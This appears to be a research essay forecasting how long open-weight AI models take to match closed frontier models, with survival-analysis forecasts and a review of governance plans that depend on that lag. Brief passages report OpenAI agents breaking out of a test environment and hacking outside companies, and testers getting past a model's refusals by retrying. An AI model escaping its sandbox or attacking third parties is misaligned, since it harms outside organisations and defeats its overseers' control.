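Cloutier and colleagues found that catch-up times halved with each generation, from about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5. If this continued, the catch-up time for the next generation would be about 2.4 months.

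The pattern depends on which closed model is taken as the start of each generation. Cloutier and colleagues also say that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven and a half months after GPT-4o came out. If the generations start with GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5.2, the gaps are 7.5, 8.5 and 6 months, which is roughly flat.

The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. On Cloutier and colleagues' own set, Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5, which came out 48 days before Kimi K3's weights. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 scored lower than Fable 5, and open-weight models may not have caught up until Kimi K3.1 Pro, 148 days after Fable 5.

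Their explanation of the cycle is more useful than the halving. A leading developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out the method and catch up. A forecaster should expect catching up to take longer after a closed release that introduces a new method than after a routine upgrade.

### Forecasts by people and by software

In April 2026, forecasters at the forecasting group Sentinel expected, on average, that an open model would match the abilities of Mythos on 15 December 2026. Judged by Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Progress Index, that date was only six weeks too late. But their 90% range, from May 2026 to May 2028, was too wide for planning, and the question did not name a test for deciding whether a model had matched Mythos.

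Sentinel's forecasters later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. Their question had a clear test, but a closed Chinese model would also meet it. Scaling01's trend for China gives a little over 50% for the same score and date. In the comments, a Sentinel forecaster wrote that the trend would reach 160 if it continued, but that a chip shortage could stop it.

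Developers also make predictions. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June, Z.ai's Tang Jie told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence that he was right about general ability. But his company was trying to build such a model, which may have biased his prediction, and "on a par" is too vague to score.

FutureSearch (2026), which uses AI to produce forecasts, estimated a 13% chance that an open-weight model would rank first on a major index for at least 91 days of 2027. It gave a 35 to 45% chance that one would take first place at all, so a model that did would have about a one-in-three chance of holding it long enough. The main obstacle is that a new leader typically keeps first place for only about seven weeks.

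FutureSearch made this forecast when the best open-weight model was nine points behind on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap to three points in October, but it then rose to 12 under a new version of the index. The case for raising the 13% therefore depends on which version is used.

### Including the waits that have not ended

Four of the ten waits in the table had not ended by 27 July. Survival analysis includes them by treating the length of each one by that date as a minimum.

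The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each length at which at least one wait ended, let n be the number of waits that lasted at least that long and d the number that ended at exactly that length. The estimated chance that a wait lasts longer than t is the product of (1 − d/n) over all such lengths up to and including t.

| Length of wait | Waits that lasted at least this long | Calculation | Chance that a wait lasts longer |
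|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days | 8 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 130 days | 7 | 88% × 6/7 | 75% |
| 220 days | 4 | 75% × 3/4 | 56% |
| 251 days | 3 | 56% × 2/3 | 38% |
| 256 days | 2 | 38% × 1/2 | 19% |
| 286 days | 1 | 19% × 0 | 0% |

The waits for GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex had lasted 144 and 172 days, so they count only in the first two rows. The median wait is 251 days, the first length at which the chance of a longer wait falls below half.

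With so few waits, a small difference in scores can change the median. Kimi K3 fell 0.4 points short of GPT-5.3-Codex, well within the margin of error. Counting that as a match would end a fourth wait in 2026, at 172 days, and cut the median to 220 days. The zero in the last row means only that no finished wait has lasted longer than 286 days. Longer waits are still possible.

A smooth curve avoids these steps. Fitting a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the waits follow a bell curve, to all ten waits gives a median of about 208 days, with two-thirds of waits between 150 and 290 days. The method assumes that unfinished waits will end much as the finished ones did. Its estimates would be too short if open-weight developers were finding the newest closed models harder to match. The waits also aren't independent, since one Qwen model ended two of them.

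Survival analysis would have improved the earlier forecasts only slightly. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, the finished waits averaged 157 days. Including the unfinished waits for o3 and GPT-5 would have raised the average to 173 days, but the actual wait for Gemini 3 Pro was 251 days.

### When an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2

The worked example is a forecast of when the public will first be able to download the weights of a model that scores at least as high as Claude Fable 5.2 on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The wait starts on 9 November 2026, when Fable 5.2 came out. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 had 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337.

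The question should name the closed model to be matched, not a fixed score. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on its Intelligence Index. After a revision of the index, it scored 53, according to The Code, and Kimi K3.1 Pro then beat it with 55. A forecast that an open-weight model would "reach 66" would have looked wrong, even though one had matched Fable 5.1. The two models' scores should also come from the same day. Epoch AI warns that ECI scores can shift slightly when new results arrive, even for models whose own data have not changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index is also an item response theory estimate, so the same is probably true of it.

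The forecast starts from the median ECI wait of 208 days. Lags on the Progress Index have been shorter. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the model was 84 days behind on the Progress Index and about 133 days behind on the ECI. Scaling 208 days by that ratio gives about 130 days on the Progress Index.

Three things suggest a longer wait than that:

- Fable 5.2 was a large step. The closed record rose by at most 14 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and then by about 31 between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.
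- Leading developers are making their models harder to distil.
- Their new data centres will probably widen the gap in compute.

A median of 180 days allows for these and puts the central date in early May 2027. Raising it from 130 days is a judgement. Someone who thinks followers now catch up faster, as Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests, might choose 130.

The curve should have a wider spread than the ten ECI waits, because they are few and come from a different index. Raschka found that an open-weight model matched Fable 5.1 within 64 days, but a curve fitted to those waits alone gives that less than one chance in a thousand. A curve with a median of 180 days and nearly twice the spread gives it a chance of about 4%, and puts two-thirds of the probability between about 100 and 330 days.

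These figures assume that developers keep publishing their strongest models, so the forecast includes a second scenario in which they stop. The record of Z.ai and Moonshot suggests about a 17% chance that their next leading model stays closed. China's proposed export rules could stop several developers' releases at once, so the forecast puts the chance of a general halt to Chinese releases near the frontier at 20%. In that scenario, open-weight developers in other countries would have to match Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and those developers would also lose the Chinese models and research they now build on, so the forecast doubles the median wait to 360 days.

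| By this date | Days after Fable 5.2 | If Chinese developers keep publishing (80%) | If they stop (20%) | Combined chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 112 | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| 1 June 2027 | 204 | 58% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 September 2027 | 296 | 80% | 37% | 71% |
| 1 December 2027 | 387 | 90% | 55% | 83% |
| 1 June 2028 | 570 | 97% | 78% | 93% |

Each combined figure is 80% of the third column plus 20% of the fourth. The forecast is even odds of a match by 1 June 2027, with about a one-in-six chance of a match by March and a similar chance of none by December.

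The March figure is less smooth than it looks because new models come out months apart. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro at intervals of 83, 98 and 100 days. If it keeps that pace, its next model will arrive in late January or February and the one after that in April or May, so it will probably release one model before 1 March and two before 1 June.

### Scoring the forecast

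The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a match and 0 for no match. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The score for the whole forecast is the average over the five dates. The table compares the worked forecast with a simple rival that puts the probability of a match at 0% until four months after Fable 5.2 and 100% from then on.

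| If the match comes on | Worked forecast | Certain match after four months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2027 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 15 October 2027 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The rival wins if the match comes in April, because it was right on all five dates, but loses badly if it comes in October, because it was certain and wrong on two of them. A forecaster who gives a single date can do very well once by luck, so one result is weak evidence about the method.

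The five dates are not five separate tests either, since one event settles them all. A fair comparison needs many closed models. Forecasters can get some by going back to each closed record in the ECI table, making a forecast with only the data available that day, and scoring it. They should fix the rules for choosing the median and spread before looking at the results, to avoid tuning the method to the past. They should then make a forecast for each new closed record on the day it appears, so that the list of scored forecasts grows every few months.

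### What should change the forecast

The forecast changes as time passes without a match. If there is no match by 1 March 2027, the chance of one by 1 June falls from 50% to (50 − 17) / (100 − 17), or 40%. A long wait is also evidence that developers have stopped publishing. If there is no match by 1 June, the chance that Chinese developers have stopped publishing rises from 20% to about 33%, even without any news of a ban.

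An announcement should change the forecast a great deal. Moonshot published the weights of its last two leading models within two weeks of announcing them, and it met the date it had promised for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot announced a model that matched Fable 5.2 and gave a date for the weights, the chance of an open-weight match within a month would be about 90%. The same announcement without a date would be much weaker evidence of a match, and would raise the chance that the company was keeping its best model closed.

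A new open-weight record below 368 is also informative. The central forecast puts the open-weight record about halfway from 337 to 368, or around 352, by early February. A Moonshot release in February that scored 340 would suggest that open-weight models won't reach 368 until well after May.

If China required export approval for each release and showed no sign of approving the strongest models, the chance of a halt might rise from 20% to 60%. The chance of a match by 1 June would then fall to 33%. If the government instead approved a model near the frontier under the new rule, the chance of a halt should fall below 20%.

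A stronger closed model should change the forecast very little, because the forecast is about matching Fable 5.2. A Fable 6 would widen the score gap, but Fable 5.2 would still be the model to match. The match might even come slightly sooner, because trailing developers would have a better model to learn from.

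## What governance plans assume about the gap

Many plans for managing AI work only if open-weight models stay behind closed ones for long enough. Few give a figure for this lag, and those that do often use the time open-weight models took to match earlier closed models, when they need an estimate of how long open-weight models will take to match current ones.

| Plan | Number it relies on | Which lag that is | If the lag is shorter than assumed |
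|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | 6 to 12 months | Forward, in hacking | Attackers have the ability before defenders have fixed the flaws |
| Company frameworks that allow weaker safeguards once rivals catch up | None stated | Forward, in each dangerous ability | Closed developers may relax their safeguards sooner |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | None, since compute stands in for ability | A capable model trained on little compute escapes the strictest duties |
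| Export controls | A "decisive lead" | Between countries, including secret models | The lead is too short to use |
| US testing scheme that leaves out open-weight models | More than zero | Backward, in hacking | A new danger appears first in a model nobody had to test |
| Slowdowns by leading companies | A lead longer than the pause | Forward, for everyone who doesn't pause | Followers take the lead |
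| Adaptation | None, as it takes spread for granted | Forward | Less of the work is finished |

### Six to twelve months

Until July 2026, according to Axios, estimates that put China "six to 12 months behind" reassured American AI leaders and policymakers. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that China was roughly six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind.

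Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the same range for hacking on 5 May. He guessed that other leading laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). He said the world had roughly that long to fix the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview was finding.

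Amodei was using a backward lag as a countdown. The Financial Times opinion piece *China’s own Mythos is coming* did so more openly. It put Chinese models about seven months behind and concluded that "seven months is therefore the window to harden America's entire digital infrastructure". That follows only if Chinese developers improve as fast as American ones did, and if the count starts when Mythos Preview appeared. A countdown should also get shorter as time passes, but four weeks after Amodei spoke, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) again predicted that many other companies would have models of this class "within 6 to 12 months".

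Moonshot announced Kimi K3 ten weeks after Amodei's statement, and Axios presented the two together as a sign of how quickly an American lead could shrink. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". The blogger Zvi disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

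Amodei had been talking about hacking, while the excitement over Kimi K3 was about coding and general benchmarks. A week after the announcement, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading closed models at hacking, so it did not refute him. GLM-5.3 was a harder test of his claim. Z.ai published its weights on 28 August, 115 days after Amodei spoke and 87 days after Anthropic repeated the range, and Anthropic later judged that abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. Z.ai is only one developer, not the "many" Amodei described, and Epoch AI's hacking index suggests a somewhat longer lag. Still, Anthropic's judgement implies that the low end of its range was too high.

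### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a strong closed model so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent. AISI calls this head start "a window for cyber defenders with access to the most capable closed systems". In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a senior AISI official's view that open models might be only five to seven months behind. On that estimate, the window that opened with the limited release of Mythos Preview on 7 April would close between early September and early November. GLM-5.3 was released ten days before the start of that range.

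The window is shorter for defenders who get access late. Anthropic began with about 50 partners and added roughly 150 organisations on 2 June. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, the original partners had a head start of 143 days and the later group had 87. Anthropic opened a wider programme for qualifying security professionals on 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so by the same measure anyone who first got access then had no head start.

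Anthropic estimates that "hundreds of thousands of organizations" will probably need the most advanced tools, so the 200 or so partners were at most one in a thousand. Their importance is out of proportion to their number, because many maintain software that others use. For most of them, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Flaws also have to be fixed once they are found. Anthropic said in its 22 May update that progress was now limited by "how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" them. Amodei had said only a small fraction were fixed. The security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none had been patched, and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Users are protected only after they install a fix. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, said companies used to have a week or two to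 install one and now needed to do it in minutes.

Anthropic said at launch that defending the world's systems "might take years". If so, no plausible lag is long enough to finish the work, and the programme has to be judged by how much of the most important software it protects in time.

### Testing a plan against the forecast

A plan that needs P months of preparation succeeds only if the forward lag in the relevant ability is longer than P plus any delay before defenders get access. Nobody has published data on enough completed waits in hacking to fit a curve, but the forecast for matching Claude Fable 5.2 on a general index can serve as a substitute. It gives an 80% chance that Chinese developers keep publishing model weights, in which case the median wait is 180 days, and a 20% chance that they stop, in which case it is 360 days. The overall median is just under seven months, at the upper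 end of AISI's range of four to seven months for hacking.

| Preparation needed | Chance of finishing in time | If defenders get access two months late | If followers are faster (medians of 130 and 260 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 89% | 67% | 77% |
| 6 months | 57% | 39% | 37% |
| 12 months | 19% | 14% | 9% |

A plan that assumes a three-month gap will probably work, one that assumes six months has little better than even odds, and one that assumes twelve will probably fail. A two-month delay in access would hurt the six-month plan about as much as open-weight developers catching up much faster.

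The mean wait is a particularly bad planning figure. In this forecast it is eight and a half months, because a few very long waits pull it up. A plan that took that long would have only a 36% chance of finishing in time. For a 90% chance, it would have to take no more than about three months.

How far towards the short end to plan depends on the harm each mistake does. Finishing early causes some overtime and disruption, while finishing late leaves systems open to attackers. If E is the harm from each month early and L the harm from each month late, the target with the least expected harm is the date by which the chance of a match is E / (E + L). If L is nine times E, that chance is 10%, which again gives three months. The median is the right target only when E and L are equal.

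Planners face a much harder problem in biology. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei called defence against engineered viruses "a multi-year operational task in the best case". The same forecast gives a 24-month plan a 3% chance. The lag in biology is largely unmeasured, but it would have to be several times longer than any lag measured elsewhere to make such a plan reasonable. Preparation for that threat has to start before any model has the ability.

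### Company safety frameworks

Several closed developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases something equally dangerous with fewer protections. OpenAI wrote in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", and to announce any adjustment. Anthropic included a similar clause in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model would not qualify if another available model had the same ability.

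The forward lag therefore determines how long these companies must keep their strictest safeguards, and open weights make the change permanent. DeepSeek's new policy has the same feature, requiring only standard procedures for a model below the best open-weight result so far.

The danger is that a company misreads the gap and relaxes its safeguards too early. In July, Kimi K3 was close to Fable 5 on general indexes but far behind the leading American models at hacking. A company relying on general indexes would have loosened its safeguards against hacking while attackers still had no model as capable. The comparison should use independent tests of the ability the safeguard covers, run on weights that people can already download.

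### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, but "this exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks". Developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations.

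That threshold assumes that followers need about as much compute as leaders to build dangerous models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well under the threshold, yet the model matched o1-preview on several tests. The newest open-weight models are far larger and probably exceed the threshold, but copying will keep producing strong models with less compute.

The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. This standard moves with the frontier, so an open-weight model could fall short of it despite having the abilities that caused alarm six months earlier. The Commission may also ask a developer to "withdraw or recall the model". A closed developer could comply, but an open-weight developer could only stop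 distributing its own copy.

### Export controls

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it wrote that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", but it didn't say how long a decisive lead is. In July, Amodei argued that China could not build more powerful models than the US without American chips, though distillation could still bring it "to within a few months of the US frontier".

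His main fear is that an authoritarian government will gain lasting military superiority, and the open-weight lag is only indirect evidence of that risk. He points out that the most dangerous model might be "trained in secret" and given only to the Chinese army. If Chinese developers have stronger unpublished models, the American lead is shorter than the open-weight lag.

Observers disagree about whether the controls are working. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had used restricted chips, some of them through clusters in Thailand, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Supporters can treat any smuggling as a reason to enforce the rules, which several bills before Congress would do. Under the rough formula linking compute to the lag, ending all copying would lengthen the lag from about six months to twelve, assuming a tenfold compute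 gap and fast-growing leaders. That is a real gain, but it is too short for a plan that needs several years of superiority.

### Slowdowns and pauses

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

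If one company pauses alone, its closed rivals matter more than open-weight developers, because they would catch up within one to three months by Amodei's May estimate. If all the leading American companies paused, the open-weight forecast gives a 43% chance that open-weight models would match theirs within six months and an 81% chance within twelve. Those figures are probably a little high for a pause, because followers would have no new models to copy. Even so, if only American companies paused, and for a long time, someone else would probably be at the frontier by the end.

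The petitioners asked the US government to support an international effort, which would avoid this problem by including the followers. Fortune (2026) reported that many people worry a pause would hand China the advantage, and that some experts suggest a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification. Such a slowdown depends on whether governments can check who is training which models, not on the size of the gap.

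### The 2026 debate over restricting open weights

Parts of the Trump administration had tried to restrict Chinese open-weight models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals:

- putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American access without a licence
- issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using the models
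- making American companies that hosted the models liable for breaches
- using supply-chain powers against the models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, opposed "premature restrictions on open models". By early August, 235 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

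The Trump administration treated distillation and the open release of models as separate issues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over distillation, while the White House defended open models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). In August, the White House finished a voluntary scheme for testing leading models before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that nothing in the scheme restricts open models already released, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the scheme would not apply to open models at all. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation and was turning to narrower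 measures such as procurement bans. Officials also discussed making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

Leaving open-weight models out of testing makes sense only while they trail closed models in every dangerous ability, because testers will then have already seen each ability in a closed model. Open-weight models already lead on a few ordinary benchmarks. If one led in hacking, the public could have it before the government had tested any comparable model.

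#### The case for restricting them

Developers can't withdraw published weights, monitor the copies or keep safeguards on them. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. Most abilities may help defenders as much as attackers, but one exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and Amodei thinks biology is the most likely one. He worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

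Critics reply that the restrictions under discussion would not constrain the people who cause harm. A ban on use by American companies leaves attackers free to download the model, as Amodei says. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which favours restrictions backed by test evidence, accepts that a prohibition cannot recall weights already on someone's server. A ban on publishing by American developers would also do little currently, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their release dates determine when attackers get a given ability. An American ban would start to matter if Beijing stopped those releases. An effective rule would have to cover both countries, which is why Amodei wants global testing and hopes that China shares an interest in preventing biological weapons.

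#### The case for keeping them free

Defenders need tools that nobody can take away. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 12 June the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, and the company cut off every customer. A hospital or foreign government that relied on those models for security lost them overnight. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used open-weight models to help defend itself, according to The Decoder. The signatories of the open letter also call a few closed models "single points of failure", which can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Many signatories benefit from open models because they sell chips, hosting or software, much as Anthropic benefits from closed ones.

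The main reply is that defenders' access helps only if they can act as fast as attackers. That may be possible in cybersecurity, where a company can install a fix in hours, but not in biology. The letter's comparison with open-source software also has a weakness, because maintainers of open-source code can publish a fix that users install, but a developer can't repair copies of a model whose users want the dangerous behaviour. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

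For hacking, the case for openness is currently stronger than the case for restriction, although the Hugging Face episode is a single example from an unusually skilled company. The case for restriction is stronger for biology, but it rests on an untested argument about defence times. The two camps are closest on testing. The letter's signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and Amodei wants tests before release. Released weights can't be recalled, so testing has to happen before release, because acting after harm occurs would be too late.

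### Plans that treat spread as certain

Import AI observes that most AI policy ideas "rest on control", meaning that a few companies run the models and governments can intervene with those companies. Adaptation plans do not assume this. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that institutions must adapt to powerful AI tools being widely available, and the UK's cyber agency has urged organisations to strengthen basic security and use AI in their defences.

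Adaptation plans suffer less from a wrong forecast than the others do. If the lag is longer than expected, a company has paid for automatic updates a little early, but they still protect it against attackers who misuse closed models. If the lag is shorter, the defences it has finished still help. Planners need a forecast mainly to decide how much to spend and what to do first. Adaptation works badly where no quick defence exists.

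### Triggers that survive a wrong forecast

A plan can avoid much of the risk of a wrong forecast by tying its steps to events that people can observe.

- **Start** when a closed model first shows the ability in tests with its safeguards off, even if the developer hasn't released it. Anthropic had an early Mythos Preview in use on 24 February, 42 days before partners got access. Hassabis has proposed that companies share models with testers up to 30 days before release, which would allow an early start if the testers warned defenders.
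- **Finish** the most important work within three months, beginning with the systems whose failure would do the most damage.
- **Speed up** when an open-weight model gets part of the way. GLM-5.2's 24% on ExploitBench came 73 days before GLM-5.3's 54%. Testers reported Kimi K3's first complete attack on AISI's simulated network only 36 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so a trigger that waits for a complete attack leaves much less time.
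- **Take emergency steps** when a developer announces a matching model. Moonshot and Z.ai have recently published weights 11 to 14 days after announcing a model. That is long enough to force updates and disconnect exposed systems, but not to rewrite software. Government testers assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its announcement, so they could confirm the threat in time.

A three-month deadline counted from 7 April 2026 would have ended on 7 July, 52 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A six-month deadline, the low end of Anthropic's range, would have ended 40 days after their release. A developer might publish a model without announcing it, in which case only the deadline would protect anyone.
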